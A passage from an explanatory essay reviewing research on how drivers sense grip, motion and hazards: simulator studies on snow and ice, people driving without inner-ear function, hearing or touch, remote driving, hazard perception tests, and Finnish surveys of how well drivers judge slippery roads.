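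Romano and colleagues studied steering force on slippery surfaces and compared their simulator with real snow and ice. In early 2015, eight Jaguar Land Rover test drivers, who had between one and 30 seasons of winter testing experience, drove a Jaguar with its stability control off at Arjeplog in northern Sweden. They drove a slalom on packed snow, changed lanes across a strip of polished ice, and circled a snow track at the highest speed they could control. The following winter, they repeated these tasks in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds, either with everything working, without steering force, or without motion.

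In the slalom, the drivers made about 0.5 large steering reversals per second in the real car, 0.6 in the simulator without steering force and 0.7 in the simulator without motion. Without steering force they also swung wider, to 3.6 metres instead of 2.8. Some of the difference came from the simulator itself, because the drivers worked harder and swung wider than in the car even with both steering force and motion on. On the circle, removing either one had no clear effect.

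The drivers rated the complete simulator about 70 per cent realistic, compared with 60 per cent without steering force and 40 per cent without motion. Motion seems to matter more than steering force for expert drivers on snow. Because there were only eight drivers, the researchers focused on the size of the differences and ran no formal significance tests.

In *Drivers' Perception of Loss of Adherence in Bends* (2011), Denoual and colleagues studied whether drivers notice a loss of grip. They made the tyres lose grip in simulated bends by different amounts and for different lengths of time, and drivers could tell these cases apart. Drivers relied mainly on the steering force in a stationary simulator, and on both the force and the motion in a moving one. They can evidently feel how badly a car is sliding, but only once they are already in the bend.

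### Ice that looks like asphalt

The Swedish friction experiment that Zein mentions was probably Wallman's 1997 simulator study. People drove on a summer road and on five winter roads with different levels of friction. They drove more slowly on every winter road than on the summer road, but their speeds did not differ significantly among the winter roads. Wallman concluded that vision is by far the most important influence on speed, and that drivers judge friction very poorly.

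The conclusion about vision is the better supported of the two. At a steady speed, the drivers may have felt too little difference between the winter roads to judge how slippery they were, or they may have noticed the difference and kept their speed anyway. Either way, they would have needed much more room to stop on the slipperiest roads.

Kircher and Thorslund (2009), in *Effects of road surface appearance and low friction warning systems*, separated the look of a road from its friction more directly. At the Swedish road research institute VTI, 75 people drove in a simulator on roads where some of the ice was visible and some looked like asphalt. One group had no warning system, and three groups each had a different version. Drivers without a warning went more slowly on the slippery stretch that looked icy than on the stretches that looked dry. Drivers with a warning also slowed down for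 the ice that looked like asphalt. In terms of Bayes' rule, the warning raised the odds of ice before the driver looked at the road.

The University of Leeds' *Weather related intelligent speed adaptation* (1998) describes a simulator experiment in which British and Finnish drivers faced black ice with either no help, roadside signs, warnings inside the car, or a system that automatically slowed the car on slippery stretches. Neither kind of warning changed their driving enough. The automatic system made the slippery stretches safer and also raised overall travel speed, perhaps because drivers no longer felt they had to be careful everywhere.

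The wording of the warnings may explain why they worked in one experiment and not in the other. Researchers who tested the automatic system in a simulator concluded that drivers unused to ice need specific advice on what to do, even if the warning is clear. A driver told only that the road is slippery still has to guess how much to slow down. In Kircher and Thorslund's experiment, drivers generally went slowest with the version that displayed a recommended speed, and they liked it best.

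### What a simulator leaves out

Simulated motion is weak because the platform soon runs out of room. On the Swedish snow circle, the drivers averaged 44 km/h at a radius of 55.5 metres, a constant sideways acceleration of 2.7 metres per second squared. A platform that reproduced this directly would travel 5.4 metres in two seconds, and the sliding table under the Leeds simulator is only 5 metres long. Simulators often tilt the cabin instead, because the otoliths respond to tilt and acceleration in the same way. A tilt of 16° reproduces the sideways push, but the cabin has to tilt slowly or the inner ear detects the rotation. Ice is easier to simulate than dry asphalt in this respect, since low friction keeps the accelerations small.

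The ice is harder to imitate. In the simulator, the same drivers circled the snow at 49 km/h and slightly closer to the centre than in the real car, which takes about 29 per cent more sideways force from the tyres. The real car also stopped responding normally to the steering far more often than the simulated one. Romano and colleagues suggest that the real surface was less even, or that the simulated tyres did not lose grip suddenly enough. Simulated ice may therefore be milder and more predictable than real ice.

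A crash in a simulator also can't injure the driver. Someone who would slow down for a bridge that might be icy may cross a simulated one at full speed, so these experiments could make people look less cautious than they are. The lane change across ice is weak evidence of this. Drivers hit about one cone in every two attempts in the simulator and almost none in the real car, but the simulated strip of ice was a metre too wide and possibly more slippery.

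Some people cannot tolerate simulators. Three of the 15 people who started the experiment by Wolters and colleagues withdrew with signs of motion sickness, and Pandi excluded 18 of 160 because of discomfort. If the people who feel ill are those who rely most on the inner ear, excluding them would make motion seem less important than it is.

The short length of the experiments could instead exaggerate how much a driver needs a sense. Pandi's participants drove for only four minutes in each condition, and in the slalom studies, people began to make up for missing motion within a few runs. At first, drivers rely on habits formed over years of having the signal, and those habits lead them into mistakes. With months to adjust, they might learn to manage without the signal.

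## Drivers who lack a sense

Some people have had years to learn to drive without one of their senses. Some are deaf, some have lost the balance organs in their inner ears to illness, and some cannot feel their arms and legs. If driving requires the missing sense, they should drive worse in real traffic and have more crashes than other people.

Crash figures alone can mislead. People with Ménière's disease have attacks of vertigo, a false sense of spinning that comes from the inner ear. In a Finnish survey of 548 of them by Pyykkö and colleagues, 0.9 per cent had a crash in a year, compared with 1.7 per cent of the general population. The disease is unlikely to make people better drivers, and in *Driving Ability in Patients with Dizziness* (2022), Uwents, Jorissen and colleagues suggest that the patients had changed their habits. About 8 per cent avoided driving, and 81 per cent took precautions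 such as staying off the road during symptoms, in the dark or in rain.

People who cope worst without a sense may stop driving, so a sample of current drivers leaves them out. Some countries' laws exclude others. Germany generally treats people who have lost the balance organs on both sides as unfit to drive, while Finland, Sweden and Denmark have no restrictions for inner-ear disorders. The drivers who remain may also have learned to get the same information from another sense.

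Other differences between drivers who lack a sense and those who have it can make that sense look more important to driving than it is. Hearing and balance tend to decline with age, as do eyesight and reaction speed. Dizzy people are often anxious, and some take drugs that affect their driving.

### Without the inner ear

MacDougall, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *On-road assessment of driving performance in bilateral vestibular-deficient patients*, studied three men aged 63 to 69 with little or no function in the balance organs of either inner ear. The men drove for 20 minutes on public roads, changing lanes, cornering, pulling into traffic and parking. The team recorded where they looked, how steady their gaze was and how they moved their heads, and found few differences from healthy people of the same age. The researchers concluded that people can drive well without working balance organs.

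Three men are enough to support that conclusion, but too few to show how many people with the condition could do the same. The measurements are also better evidence of how the men watched the traffic than of how they would have corrected a skid.

Cohen and colleagues interviewed 118 people with inner-ear disorders, along with healthy people, for *Driving disability and dizziness* (2003). The patients reported trouble changing lanes, staying in lane, getting into and out of parking spaces and driving around ramped car parks. They had most difficulty when they could see less, had to move their heads quickly or had to keep track of where they were, but they reported no more crashes or traffic offences than the healthy group.

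*Assessment of self-reported driving ability in patients with bilateral vestibulopathy* (Moyaert, 2026) describes a pilot study of 20 people with vestibular loss on both sides (average age 61.6). Most reported little difficulty on familiar roads in daylight but struggled at night, in bad weather, on uneven roads and when doing several things at once. Most described themselves as patient, careful drivers, and only one blamed a crash on the condition.

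Cue combination predicts this pattern, because the inner ear adds little to clear sight but more when the view is poor. However, most people find driving harder at night and in the rain, and the pilot study had no healthy comparison group.

Uneven roads cause trouble for a different reason. Without the inner ear's reflex for steadying the eyes, the scene can appear to jump when the car hits a bump, making road signs hard to read. Some of the patients' difficulties may therefore come from blurred vision rather than from being unable to feel acceleration. A self-driving car also has to cope with camera shake, but it doesn't need an inner ear to do so.

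Wei and Agrawal (2017), in *Vestibular Dysfunction and Difficulty with Driving*, analysed a survey of 3,071 Americans aged 50 or over. Participants tried to stand on a foam pad with their eyes closed for 30 seconds, which forced them to balance mainly by the inner ear. Of those who failed, 13 per cent reported difficulty driving in familiar places by day, compared with 5 per cent of those who passed. After adjusting for age, sex, eyesight and other differences, the study found that those who failed had roughly twice the odds of reporting difficulty.

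Of the 279 people the researchers counted as having difficulty, 189 had said they could not drive at all. The survey is therefore better evidence about who gives up driving than about how the others drive. The balance test is also crude, since more than half of the participants failed it.

Larger studies of crashes have produced conflicting results. In a later survey of 30,145 American adults, Wei and Agrawal found that 0.4 per cent of people with inner-ear vertigo had been injured in a crash while driving in the previous three months, compared with 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The higher figure is based on only about 18 people. Huppert and colleagues used a German health insurer's records to count whiplash injuries among 25,448 people with vestibular neuritis, a disorder of the balance nerve, and 4,509 with Ménière's disease. The injuries were no more common after the diagnosis than before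 it.

Comparing patients with their earlier selves removes many of the differences between groups. But if the patients drove less after the diagnosis, an unchanged number of injuries would mean more injuries per kilometre. Passengers also get whiplash, and it can happen without a car crash. Uwents and colleagues found the research too varied and contradictory to establish whether dizziness causes worse driving.

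Most of this research also concerns faulty signals, but the question for self-driving cars is whether a driver can manage without a signal. MacDougall and colleagues suggest that people with damage on one side may find driving harder than people with damage on both. This is plausible because the brain compares signals from the two ears and may interpret an imbalance as rotation. Drivers who get a false signal have to learn to ignore it, while those with no signal from either ear can learn to rely on sight.

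In 1985, Page and Gresty described six people with vestibular deficits who felt their cars veering or tipping over when the cars were doing neither. According to *Motorist's Disorientation Syndrome*, a review of such cases, the illusions occurred on monotonous roads at more than 45 mph, when a lorry overtook, and on hilltops and winding descents. Drivers at high speed on an open road have little nearby scenery against which to check a false sense of turning, and an overtaking lorry fills part of their view with misleading motion.

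### Deaf drivers

*The Totally Deaf Driver in California, Part I* (Coppin and Peck, 1963) compared the driving records of deaf and hearing people matched on age, sex, occupation, area of residence and annual mileage. Matching on mileage mattered because deaf people in California drove more than hearing people. The deaf men had 1.8 times as many crashes as the hearing men but a similar number of traffic violations. The records of deaf and hearing women did not differ significantly.

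The similar number of violations makes recklessness a less likely explanation for the deaf men's extra crashes. But very few of the deaf drivers had taken formal driving lessons, and the matching did not account for that. If deafness itself caused the extra crashes, the deaf women should also have crashed more, unless they drove in situations where hearing mattered less or there were too few of them to reveal a difference.

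In 1976, American regulators cited this result as a basis for barring deaf people from driving commercial vehicles across state lines. Several other studies from the 1960s had found that deaf drivers crashed less often than hearing drivers, but most did not account for age, sex or mileage.

Later reviews have not found that drivers with hearing loss consistently crash more than others. Austroads' *Relevance to the driving task*, part of the Australian guidance on fitness to drive, concludes from a small number of good studies that hearing loss has no effect on crash risk. It suggests that people who know they hear badly drive more cautiously and rely more on sight and vibration. *Investigating the Safety and Training of Commercial Motor Vehicle Operation* (2024), a report by the Upper Great Plains Transportation Institute in the United States, found no clear evidence that deaf lorry and bus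 drivers crash more often. Driving schools told the institute that, after some trial and error with their first deaf student, teaching deaf people was mostly no harder or slower than teaching others.

These reviews do not necessarily contradict the Californian result. Coppin and Peck studied people who were totally deaf, whereas much of the later research concerns older people who hear poorly but may still notice a siren. Some of it also relies on self-reported hearing. *Age-Related Diseases and Driving Safety* mentions a study of 3,654 drivers in a country where people drive on the left. Those who reported poor hearing in the right ear had more crashes. The finding is plausible because the driver's right ear is next to the window there, but testing each ear separately also makes a chance finding more likely.

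Hearing may matter most to drivers with poor eyesight. Rapoport, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *An International Review of Motor Vehicle Collision Risk with Medical Conditions*, found that older people with hearing loss had more crashes only if their eyesight was also impaired. Their risk was 1.5 times as high when they could not see fine detail and 2.4 times as high when they had trouble seeing faint contrasts. Poor eyesight alone may explain part of this, but the pattern is also consistent with deaf drivers normally compensating by looking.

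### Driving without touch

Ian Waterman was 19 when an illness destroyed the nerve fibres that carry touch and the sense of limb position from below his neck. He can still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that move his muscles are intact. His doctor, the neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole, writes in *Movement without touch* (Oxford University Press) that Waterman lost all automatic movement. He learned to move again by planning each action and watching whether his body carried it out, so he falls over if the lights go out.

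Waterman also drives. In Radiolab's *The Butcher's Assistant* (2010), he says that his car is an automatic with hand controls, that he reacts as quickly as anybody else, and that he plans ahead. His friend Cole adds that Waterman usually drives faster than other people. No driving test or crash record supports these interview remarks, but they do establish that a man who cannot feel the steering wheel drives a car.

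It is surprising that he can drive, because he says he loses all connection with his hand when he looks away from it, and a driver has to look at the road. Perhaps, as long as his hands stay on the wheel, he can tell what they have done by seeing how the car moves.

*Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* (Miall, Kitchen and colleagues, 2018) makes this more plausible. Waterman and two women with similar losses reached for a target 20 cm away while holding the handle of a robot that pushed their hands sideways. A mirror hid their hands, but a cursor could show where their hands were. With the cursor, the three could tell which way the robot was pushing as well as healthy people could, and they learned to correct for the force. Similarly, a driver could presumably tell by sight that a car pulls to one side.

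Without the cursor, the three patients needed a harder push from the robot to tell its direction, but they could still do it. In healthy people, the push also moved the head slightly, and that movement indicated the direction about as well as the patients could judge it without the cursor. All three patients had normal balance organs, so they may have sensed the force there. Waterman drives without road feel in his hands, but his balance organs presumably still let him feel the car brake, turn or begin to spin.

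Moving this way takes constant attention. In *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*, Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021) asked Waterman to write and draw while repeating an audiobook aloud. They found little sign that he could make even simple drawings automatically. They also tested a 40-year-old woman born without any sense of touch or limb position. She signed her name faster while repeating the audiobook, which suggests she had learned to do it partly without thinking.

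A machine trained without touch is more like her than like Waterman, because it has never learned to depend on touch. Her signature is weak evidence about anything as complicated as driving, but it suggests that the effort Waterman needs may come partly from losing the sense as an adult.

### Driving from a distance

A remote driver steers a real car from a desk while watching video from its cameras. The driver's senses work normally, but the driver cannot feel the car's movements or the forces on its tyres unless equipment reproduces them. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) calls this a "physical disconnection" between the operator and the vehicle.

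In one experiment, 18 people drove a car-sized vehicle through an obstacle course by remote control. The experimenters compared different displays, including a view from above the vehicle, to find out which helped most. The experiment shows that people can complete such a task from a distance, but because only the display varied, it cannot show how much the drivers were hindered by not feeling the vehicle move.

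Delay makes remote driving even harder to compare with ordinary driving. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a test over a mobile phone network in which the car sometimes took up to 0.75 seconds to carry out a steering command. The researchers considered their system safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed the car travels about four metres during the longest delay, and at 80 km/h it would travel almost 17. When a remote driver steers badly, the cause may therefore be the delay, the narrow view or the lack of motion.

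Some engineers try to restore the missing signals. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a driving station with three screens, a moving seat, sound from the car and vibrations that reproduce those of the vehicle. The steering wheel also resists turning, but the resistance comes from a simulated spring that returns the wheel to the centre. The force of such a spring depends only on how far the driver has turned the wheel, so the steering would feel the same on ice as on dry asphalt, though the moving seat might still reveal a slide.

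An experimenter could repeat the simulator experiments on a real road by turning the seat, sound and vibration on and off while people drove the same car with the same delay.

### Ordinary roads and icy ones

In daylight, on familiar roads, at least some people can drive without working balance organs, without hearing, or without feeling in their hands. This weakens any claim that a driver needs all the senses. It doesn't show that sight alone is enough, because each of these people lacked only one sense. The deaf drivers could feel the car move, and the men without balance organs could feel the seat press against their backs.

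None of the studies tested these drivers on ice. An ordinary bend on dry asphalt uses little of the available grip, and the driver can see the bend coming, so a missing signal about the tyres may make no difference. The signal could matter when the car begins to slide, but many people with inner-ear disorders avoid driving in bad weather, and a 20-minute drive in normal traffic is unlikely to include a slide.

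Crash totals would hardly reveal the problem either. If 2 per cent of crashes happened on ice and losing a sense doubled the number of those crashes, the total would rise by only 2 per cent. Researchers would need about 40,000 crashes in each of the two groups they compared to detect that rise reliably.

A driver who loses a sense in middle age may already have spent decades learning where roads freeze and how a slide begins. *Dizziness and Driving From a Patient Perspective*, a Dutch survey of 432 patients, included only people who had driven before they became dizzy. Of these, 44 per cent reported difficulties, according to *Vestibular Contributions to Health and Disease, Volume II*. Such people may still slow down before a shaded bridge because of what they once felt there, so their driving cannot show whether someone could learn the same caution without ever feeling a car slide.

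Losing a sense might also make little difference on ice, where even the change drivers feel through the steering comes too late for most of them to use. A fair test would compare people with and without balance organs, matched for winter driving experience, on a frozen track where the grip is changed without telling them. If both groups began correcting a slide equally soon, the inner ear would matter less on ice than the simulator experiments suggest.

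## How well drivers anticipate hazards: tests, surveys and crash records

New drivers usually see and hear at least as well as older ones, yet they crash more often. Researchers have spent decades looking for the skill that new drivers lack. The best-studied candidate is hazard perception, the ability to anticipate what is about to happen on the road. Drivers develop it over years in traffic, but roadside surveys suggest that they learn much less about ice in that time.

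### How the tests work

Britain added a hazard perception test to its theory exam for learner drivers in 2002. The government's guide, *Hazard perception test*, describes 14 films of everyday road scenes. Candidates click a mouse when they see a "developing hazard", something that would make them change speed or direction. A parked car becomes one when its indicator starts to flash and it begins to pull out.

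One of the films contains two hazards, so there are 15 in all, each worth up to five points. According to *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (Helman, Weekley and Marino, 2025), each hazard has a five-part scoring window that opens when a skilled driver could first predict the hazard and closes once it is obvious. A click in the first part earns five points, a click in the last earns one, and a click outside the window earns nothing. If a window lasted five seconds and the parts were equal, a click 1.5 seconds after it opened would earn four points. Candidates who click continuously or in a pattern score zero. In Northern Ireland, car drivers need 44 points out of 75 to pass, according to nidirect's *Taking the theory test*.

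A click does not show what the candidate noticed. Two people may also see a child at the same moment but click at different times, because one is quicker to call the situation dangerous. Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, describe an alternative that largely avoids both problems. In a hazard prediction test, the film cuts to black just as the hazard begins to show, and people say what happens next or choose from a list. When researchers froze the last image instead of cutting to black, the test did not distinguish novices from experienced drivers, probably because everyone had time to search the picture.

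### What experienced drivers do better

Helman and colleagues showed 18 hazards from the official British films to 73 learners, more than half of whom had never driven on a road, and to 105 people who had held a licence for at least ten years. The score for each hazard was the percentage of the response window remaining when the person clicked. Experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and learners 48.3. The learners responded in time to 84 per cent of the hazards and the experienced drivers to 86 per cent, so the learners responded to nearly as many, but later. The learners did better on two hazards, and Helman and colleagues speculate that in one case the learners recognised the scene from their training materials.

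*The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* (Gharib, Zare-Sadeghi and colleagues, 2020) reports a much wider gap in Tehran, where men watched 35 short films while lying in a brain scanner. The 15 novices had held a licence for less than six months, and the 16 experienced drivers for more than ten years. Novices took an average of 3.58 seconds to respond and missed 40 per cent of the hazards, while experienced drivers took 1.32 seconds and missed 11 per cent. With so few participants the exact figures mean little, but the direction agrees with the British result. Quicker reflexes are unlikely to explain the difference, because the experienced men were about 20 years older and reactions tend to slow with age.

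Sun and Hua (2019), in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, compared hazards that stay in view with hazards that are hidden at first. They filmed 24 scenes in the Chinese city of Dalian, including a child running into the lane in full view and a pedestrian stepping out from in front of a stopped bus. The 35 experienced drivers responded sooner than the 40 novices to both kinds of hazard, and the difference was slightly larger for the visible ones. The researchers gave anyone who missed a hazard a response time far above the average. The novices missed more hazards, so part of their apparent slowness comes from not responding at all.

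Novices could be late because they look in the wrong places, but at least some of the delay seems to come after their eyes have reached the hazard. Gharib and colleagues cite several studies in which inexperienced drivers scanned the road poorly, while experienced drivers are better at watching spots where something may emerge, such as the gap in front of a bus. Sun and Hua point to film experiments in which novices looked at the hazard as soon as experienced drivers did but took longer to respond. Raftery and Wundersitz mention other eye-tracking studies that did find a difference in how soon the two groups first looked at the hazard, so the evidence is mixed.

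Drivers may see a hazard without recognising it as one, or recognise it but delay responding. *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context* (Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 225 people to a click test or a prediction test. Experienced drivers beat novices on both, so novices are both slower to call a situation dangerous and worse at working out what will happen next. Drivers who had been in collisions did worse than others only on the click test. They could apparently predict the danger as well as other drivers but responded later, perhaps because they were willing to accept more risk.

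Most studies find that experienced drivers anticipate hazards better than novices, and the skill appears to take decades of driving to acquire, according to an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. Some studies have found no advantage for experience. Sagberg and Bjørnskau found none in 2006, although they compared 130 novices with only 28 experienced drivers.

### Whether the scores predict crashes

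Raftery and Wundersitz consider a 2011 Australian study by Boufous and colleagues the best evidence, because it used official records of both test results and crashes. It followed 20,822 new drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales for a year. Those who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95 per cent interval 1.27 to 2.63). Men who had failed at least twice had 2.5 times the risk of men who passed first time, while women showed no such increase. A single failure was a weak predictor of crashes. People who fail repeatedly may also have trouble understanding the instructions or enjoy taking risks, so weak hazard perception may not account for the whole difference.

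*Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* found that drivers in Queensland who failed the test were 25 per cent more likely to crash in the following year (confidence interval 6 to 48 per cent), not counting crashes while parking or reversing. Horswill, Hill and Wetton chose the pass mark that best separated the drivers who crashed from those who did not, which probably makes the test look better than it would with a new group of drivers.

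The British results are weaker. Wells and colleagues sent questionnaires to new drivers before and after the test was introduced. In their first year, drivers who had taken it reported 3 per cent fewer of the crashes that better hazard perception might prevent. Among those who passed, the high scorers crashed at a rate 4.5 per cent lower than the lowest scorers. In California, Thomas and colleagues found no correlation between scores and police-reported crashes. They also trained new drivers to spot hazards, which raised their scores but lowered the crash rate only among men.

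The link between scores and crashes is probably real but modest. Crashes are rare, many are someone else's fault, and a driver may see the danger but be going too fast to avoid it. Raftery and Wundersitz note that hazard perception training may not address some types of crash, such as single-vehicle crashes on slippery roads.

### What the films leave out

The British films are silent, according to the driving-instruction page *About the Hazard Perception Test*. Helman and colleagues describe one hazard in which an emergency vehicle comes the other way towards a narrow bridge, and the scoring window opens when its blue lights are just visible. In a real car, a driver might hear the siren sooner. Candidates also have no steering wheel and feel no motion, so the tests measure only what people can anticipate by sight.

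Nearly all the hazards in these tests are other road users. The Tehran films showed cyclists, cars, pedestrians, animals and heavy vehicles. The Dalian films showed much the same, plus some roadworks and an obstacle beyond a bend. Sun and Hua filmed them all in fine weather. A driver could therefore get full marks without knowing about hazards such as ice forming early on bridges.

Tests in which candidates click when something begins to happen are poorly suited to ice, because on a frozen bridge nothing happens until a car slides. A prediction test would work better. The film could stop just before a shaded bridge, with the dashboard thermometer in view, and candidates could estimate how far the car would travel if the driver braked. Nobody would have to drive on ice to make the film, since the British test has used computer-generated scenes since 2015.

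### Asking drivers how slippery the road is

Finnish researchers have measured anticipation of ice more directly, by asking drivers about the road they had just driven on. *Driver assessment of road weather conditions and road weather information* (Sihvola, 2009) describes interviews with 308 drivers in the winter of 2007–08. About three quarters took place at service stations and the rest at the roadside, always near an automatic road weather station. The interviewers tried to work in bad weather, and spoke to 180 of the drivers in poor or hazardous conditions.

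These drivers should have been good judges. Few were young, about a fifth drove heavy vehicles, and more than half made the same trip at least once a week. Nearly all had been driving for more than 20 kilometres.

The road weather stations classed the road as non-slippery during 55 per cent of the interviews, almost non-slippery during 9 per cent, quite slippery during 13 per cent and slippery during 23 per cent. About half the drivers called the road slippery or very slippery, and about half called it non-slippery or almost non-slippery. Their answers did not depend on the station's classification. When the station classed the road as slippery, one driver in three called it almost non-slippery, and a few said it was not slippery at all.

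That last result comes from only about 70 interviews, so the true share could easily be from a fifth to almost a half. The stations are also an imperfect standard because each measures a small area. Sihvola points out that a road may be slippery in places even when the station measures good grip. There may also be ice at the station when the road before it is mostly clear. Finnish drivers use winter tyres in these months, many with metal studs, so their cars may have had more grip than the station's class suggests. Together, these errors would still be more likely to weaken a connection between the drivers' answers and the stations' readings than to remove it completely.

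*Kelitiedotuksen kokeminen ja vaikutukset* (Kilpeläinen and Summala, 2002), a Finnish report on road weather forecasts, cites similar results from an earlier comparison. In interviews by Heinijoki from 1994, drivers rated the road on a four-step scale from slippery to good grip. A quarter of them rated it two or three steps closer to good grip than measurements showed. The wording of the scale is unlikely to explain an error that large.

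Kilpeläinen and Summala's own survey was more favourable to drivers. They surveyed 1,460 drivers at service stations in the winter of 2001–02. They classified road conditions using data from nearby weather stations and rules that Norrman, a Swedish researcher, had developed to identify ten kinds of slipperiness. Drivers' ratings varied with the kind of slipperiness and were relatively high when snow was falling on an icy or frosted road. By the reported statistics, though, the kind of slipperiness accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The true connection may be somewhat stronger, because the nearest weather station was eight kilometres away on average and the rules were designed for a milder part of Sweden.

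Falling snow is easy to see, and drivers' judgements of slipperiness seem to track it quite well. On 15 November 2001, heavy snow fell on one of the surveyed roads until about 11.40. From around noon, drivers rated the road as less slippery and measured speeds rose. Drivers in Sihvola's study also named snowfall most often when asked what affected conditions. A driver who relies on falling snow to judge slipperiness will do reasonably well in a snowstorm but badly on a clear night after rain.

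### How much drivers slow down

At the roadside sites, police measured speeds with hidden radar before stopping the drivers. They drove 4 km/h slower when the regional forecast was poor than when it was normal. Such a reduction does little on hard ice, where slowing from 80 km/h to 75 shortens the stop only from about 126 metres to 111. To stop in the same distance as on dry asphalt at 80 km/h, a driver would have to slow to 40 km/h.

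The comparison is a little unfair to the drivers, because the forecast describes the worst conditions in a whole region. Many of the roads had good grip, so slowing to 40 km/h on them would have been pointless. Drivers also reported leaving longer gaps and avoiding overtaking. But Kilpeläinen and Summala mention Finnish measurements from 1993 in which people drove at least as fast on very slippery roads as on fairly slippery ones, and followed other cars dangerously closely about as often. Similarly, speeds hardly differed among winter roads in the Swedish simulator study.

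Road weather information may help drivers anticipate hazards. Sihvola found that when poor conditions were forecast, drivers who had received this information drove 5 km/h slower than those who had not, and rated the road as more slippery. The forecast may not have caused the difference, because people who worry about safety may be more likely both to check the forecast and to drive slowly. Kilpeläinen and Summala found no such difference in speed, but they relied on drivers' own reports of their speed, which matched the measured traffic speeds poorly. Sihvola's radar readings are better evidence, although only about 74 of the interviews took place at the roadside.

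An experiment can avoid the problem that drivers choose for themselves whether to check the forecast. Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023), in *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving*, put 36 people in a stationary simulator where an oncoming car sometimes appeared in their lane. When they were first warned by a phone message, they began to slow down before the car came into view and later reported less stress. People can evidently prepare for a danger they cannot yet see if they are warned.

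On real roads, warnings slow drivers only slightly. Luoma, Rämä and colleagues (2000) report in *Effects of variable message signs for slippery road conditions* that electronic signs warning of slippery roads lowered the average speed by 1 to 2 km/h. The bad conditions themselves had lowered it by about 5 km/h.

### Crashes on ice, snow and gravel

A Finnish estimate from 1997 put the risk of an injury crash on icy winter roads at up to 20 times the risk on dry ones with good grip. If drivers judged grip accurately and slowed down enough, ice would not raise the risk of a crash very much.

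Norrman and colleagues divided the risk more finely, using 246 crashes and three winters of weather station data from south-western Sweden. The figures below, which Kilpeläinen and Summala reprint, compare the number of crashes in each condition with the average for an equal length of time.

| Condition of the road | Crashes relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Rain or sleet on an icy road | 11.6 |
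| Snowfall with hoarfrost | 6.4 |
| Snow falling on an icy road | 6.1 |
| Light hoarfrost | 4.5 |
| Snow falling on a warm road | 3.4 |
| Freezing moisture followed by hoarfrost | 3.2 |
| Water freezing on the road | 2.6 |
| Heavy hoarfrost | 2.5 |
| Drifting snow | 1.5 |
| Hoarfrost with poor visibility | 1.5 |
| Not slippery | 0.7 |

Rain on ice is the most dangerous condition, with a figure more than 16 times that for a road that is not slippery, as the very low friction of wet ice would suggest. Road crews were already at work during all the crashes in the three most dangerous conditions, so salting and ploughing had not removed the danger.

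Light hoarfrost had a higher figure than heavy hoarfrost, possibly because drivers can see a thick white layer and slow down but easily miss a thin one. The difference could also be chance, because the 246 crashes were spread over 11 conditions and some had very few. The figures are for crashes per hour, not per kilometre driven. Sihvola found about 10 per cent less traffic in poor or hazardous conditions than in normal ones, so the risk to each driver who drove in those conditions was probably somewhat higher than the table suggests.

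Freezing water is the closest of these conditions to black ice, and its figure of 2.6 is surprisingly low. Black ice may cover only a short stretch of road, so most drivers may have met little of it during those hours. Norrman's rules and the road crews also agreed least about freezing water. Of the days when either the rules reported it or crews treated the road, both happened on only 12 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for freezing moisture followed by hoarfrost. This does not prove that crews missed the ice, because they often act on forecasts while the rules use measurements. But freezing water seems hard to predict even for people whose job is to predict it.

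None of these surveys or crash counts tested whether drivers can tell black ice from water. Researchers could test this on cold mornings, when some shaded bridges are icy and others only wet, by stopping drivers just past a bridge and asking which kind they had crossed. The drivers would need to have crossed at a steady speed, since anyone who braked might have felt whether the road was slippery.

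The crash evidence for gravel is even weaker. In the New South Wales study, young drivers from remote areas who had repeatedly failed the hazard perception test had 5.5 times the crash risk of those who passed first time, with a wide interval of 1.6 to 18.7. The study counted crashes on all surfaces. Gravel might have played a part, since many remote Australian roads are unsealed, but long distances and high speeds could explain the result just as well.

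### Why experience teaches less about ice

*Self-explaining roads* (Theeuwes, 2021) argues that drivers learn through repetition, without trying, what to expect on a road and where to look for it, much as people know where to find a knife in a stranger's kitchen. In one of Theeuwes's experiments, experienced drivers searched pictures of road scenes for a cyclist, a pedestrian or a sign. They were faster and more accurate when the object was in its usual place. When it was somewhere unexpected, as a cyclist is on an expressway, they often said it was not there.

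Traffic suits this kind of learning because drivers soon find out whether they were right. A driver who expects a parked car to pull out knows within seconds whether it did, and this happens many times a week. Drivers usually don't find out whether they were right to expect ice, because they can't tell how much grip is available until the tyres use it.

Suppose a driver crosses 200 suspicious dark patches each winter, and one in 20 is ice. Suppose also that the driver brakes or turns hard enough to notice the difference on one patch in 20, icy or not. That happens ten times a winter, but on average only once every two winters on ice. After ten winters, the driver has crossed 100 icy patches and recognised about five. The other 95 felt like ordinary road and may have led the driver to believe that the usual speed was safe.

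Slippery roads are also rare in many countries, but lack of exposure seems to matter less than lack of correction. By Norrman's rules, the Swedish roads were slippery for about a fifth of the time between November and April. Finnish drivers have long winters to practise in, yet they still judged slipperiness poorly, if Sihvola's results are right.

Experience can also lead drivers to overlook what they do not expect. Theeuwes describes a study at roundabouts in Finland, Sweden and Denmark, where cars come from the left. Drivers mainly looked left, whether or not anything was coming, and often did not turn their heads towards a cyclist approaching from the right. Those who did not look right usually failed to give way. Similarly, a commuter who has crossed the same bridge without trouble on hundreds of mornings may have learned to expect no hazards there.

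Gravel should be easier to learn than black ice. A bend that requires a friction coefficient of 0.28 uses about a third of the available grip on dry asphalt but 80 per cent on a typical gravel road. People who live on gravel roads therefore feel their cars get close to the limit in ordinary bends. If good judgement depends on correction, they should judge gravel much better than visitors do, and the gap between locals and visitors should be smaller for black ice.

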